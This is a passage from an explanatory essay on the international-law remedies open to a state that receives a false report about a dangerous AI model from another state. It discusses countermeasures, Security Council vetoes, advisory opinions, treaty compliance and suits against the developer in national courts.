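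4. The measure must be proportionate to the injury.
5. State B may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.
6. State B must end the measure once State A has complied. It must also suspend it if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions.

Proportionality limits how a state can respond. When Hungary abandoned its part of the Danube dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river to run the scheme alone. The Court held in 1997 that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. State B likewise couldn't answer one false report by ending all its cooperation with State A on air safety.

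*Corfu Channel* is a warning against the most tempting countermeasure, which would be to break into D's servers and copy the log. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the strait without Albania's consent, partly to collect the mines as evidence. The Court rejected Britain's defence of self-help and declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. Still, the mines helped Britain to prove its case, and the declaration was its only penalty. A government might conclude that the evidence was worth that penalty, but breaking into D's systems could provoke State A to retaliate.

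State B can take countermeasures only against another state, since only a state can have broken an obligation owed to it under general international law. Investment tribunals have disagreed about whether a state can rely on countermeasures as a defence when they harm a company. In a dispute with the United States over sugar, Mexico taxed drinks containing corn syrup, and American producers claimed compensation. One tribunal accepted that Mexico could in principle defend the tax as a countermeasure but found that it had not met the conditions. Another held that Mexico could not use this defence against investors at all, because the investors had rights of their own. State B might therefore have to compensate D if it seized D's data centre in response to State A's lie.

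### Lawful pressure on the developer

State B does not need these justifications for acts that are unfriendly but lawful. It can stop buying D's products, publish its own test results or refuse to renew D's licences. It can also close its market to D if its trade agreements allow this or a security exception applies. These measures affect D directly, and State B does not have to prove what State A knew.

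They can also work quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and new ways to object to the use of their data. Italy could rely on EU law and on a market that OpenAI wanted, but a small country might lose a useful service and get nothing in return. State B's hospitals would also remain exposed to criminals who use D's model from other countries.

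### The Security Council and states that refuse

The Security Council could in principle order State A to disclose the results, and under the UN Charter it may enforce the Court's judgments. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution that called on it to comply with the Court's judgment in favor of Nicaragua. The leading developers are mostly in the United States and China, so State B could expect a veto.

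A Council resolution can also weaken a state's case in court. Three days after the Court's hearings ended in the Lockerbie case, the Council ordered Libya to hand over the suspects. According to the United Nations' summary, the Court then refused Libya's request for provisional measures because duties under the Charter prevail over those under other treaties. If State A had enough support from other Council members, a resolution could similarly override State B's rights under an AI treaty.

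States also defy the Court's rulings without the Council's help. Albania didn't settle the *Corfu Channel* debt until the 1990s. Russia was still attacking Ukraine in violation of the Court's order in April 2026, according to Associated Press' *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026). AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the November judgment a "great disappointment". It is too early to say whether Myanmar will comply.

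China's reaction to the 2016 South China Sea ruling may be the most relevant precedent, because China is also home to leading AI developers. The Philippines had brought the case, and an arbitral tribunal rejected China's claims to most of the sea. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, recalls that the foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper" and that China increased pressure on its neighbours. He expects great powers to treat AI the same way.

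### Asking for an advisory opinion

An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent, because no state is the defendant. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the Court any legal question. Other UN bodies and agencies may ask about matters within their own work if the Assembly has authorised them. State B's best route is the Assembly, where no state has a veto. Vanuatu led the campaign for the climate opinion. The Assembly adopted that request by consensus in March 2023, and the Court gave its opinion 28 months later.

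In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons. It said that the organisation could deal with the effects of such weapons on health, whoever used them, but that the legality of their use was outside its work. The Court could refuse a question from the organisation about whether states must report honestly on AI for the same reason, even if the question arose from attacks on hospitals.

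The Assembly could ask: "What obligations do states have under international law to ensure that the information they give other states about dangerous AI capabilities is accurate and complete?" An opinion could resolve several of the legal uncertainties, but not State B's own dispute.

| Issue | What an opinion could do |
|---|---|
| Whether due diligence covers harm through software | Settle it in general terms |
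| Whether a state that volunteers a report must be honest without a treaty | Settle it in general terms |
| Whether a state must obtain test results from its developers | Probably give general guidance |
| Whether State A knew about the 6 in 10 | Leave it open, since the Court would avoid trying State A without its consent |
| How much State A owes State B | Leave it open |
| Whether D broke the law | Leave it open |

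The Court's advisory opinions are not binding, but they can still change what governments do. In 2019 the Court advised that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Britain at first rejected this, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to transfer sovereignty over the islands to Mauritius. Diplomatic pressure and concern about the future of a military base there also contributed to the change.

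The request could also backfire. When the Assembly asked about nuclear weapons, the judges split seven to seven on a crucial paragraph, and the Court said it couldn't decide whether using the weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Nuclear powers have relied on that uncertainty to keep their policies. If the Court advised that no general duty of honest reporting existed, State A could cite the opinion for decades. The Assembly should therefore ask only after governments have developed some practice for the Court to examine.

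### Whether law without compulsion works

The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. On this view, the dramatic refusals are misleading, because nobody reports on the thousands of treaties that states carry out every day. States comply because they want other states to trust them and keep their promises in return, and because their own courts and officials are used to following rules.

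Paul Reichler, an American lawyer who represented the Philippines and The Gambia, told Browne that China generally tries to justify its conduct under the same laws it violates. He thinks China does so because this is important to its "soft power". This is some evidence that legal rules matter even to states that break them, but a state that lies about an AI model does not have to justify the lie until someone discovers it.

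Scholars have found it difficult to separate the effect of law from the reasons states accept it. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference arose because the governments that accepted the rule were already the most inclined to follow it. Another objection is that states comply easily with treaties that require little of them. State A gives up nothing by sending a neighbour a reassuring test result, so a long record of punctual reports would not show that it would report an alarming result.

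In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties and concluded that most treaties had failed to achieve their intended effects, with trade and finance treaties the main exceptions. Of the design features they examined, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make treaties in other fields more effective. This is discouraging for a treaty that relies on goodwill, although states may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply.

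Reciprocity is more promising between states that both have something to share. The United States and China each host leading developers, and either could stop sending warnings if it caught the other lying. State B has no such developer, so it has less to withhold, though it could offer records of attacks on its hospitals, which would help State A see how criminals use D's model. Small states could increase their influence by agreeing to all stop cooperating with any state that gives one of them a false report.

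Reputation affects companies as well as governments. After heavy criticism of its slow warning about the Medicare breach, OpenAI reported a later hack in Australia much faster, without an order from an international court. But critics knew about the delay because OpenAI had disclosed the breach. Reputation gives D much less reason to disclose a test that nobody outside the company knows about.

National courts offer a stronger remedy than either of these pressures, because they can order D to pay damages. State B generally cannot sue State A in State B's courts, because states are immune from each other's courts for official acts such as sending a diplomatic report, but D has no such immunity. In many legal systems, a person who makes a careless statement can be liable to someone who relies on it, but courts limit this liability. The House of Lords held in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) that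 a company's auditors did not owe a duty to everyone who bought its shares after reading the accounts. A claimant has a better case if the speaker knew that the statement would reach that person for a particular purpose. State B should therefore ask State A to tell D, in writing, that D's reports go to State B's government for use in protecting hospitals.

Home courts may still reject a claim if a statute protects the industry. Mexico sued American gun makers in the United States, arguing that they had knowingly helped traffickers supply Mexican cartels. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2025, because a federal statute shields gun makers from most such lawsuits and Mexico had not plausibly alleged facts within an exception. If State A passed a similar statute for AI developers, State B would have to sue D in State B's own courts and look for assets of D's that those courts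 could reach.
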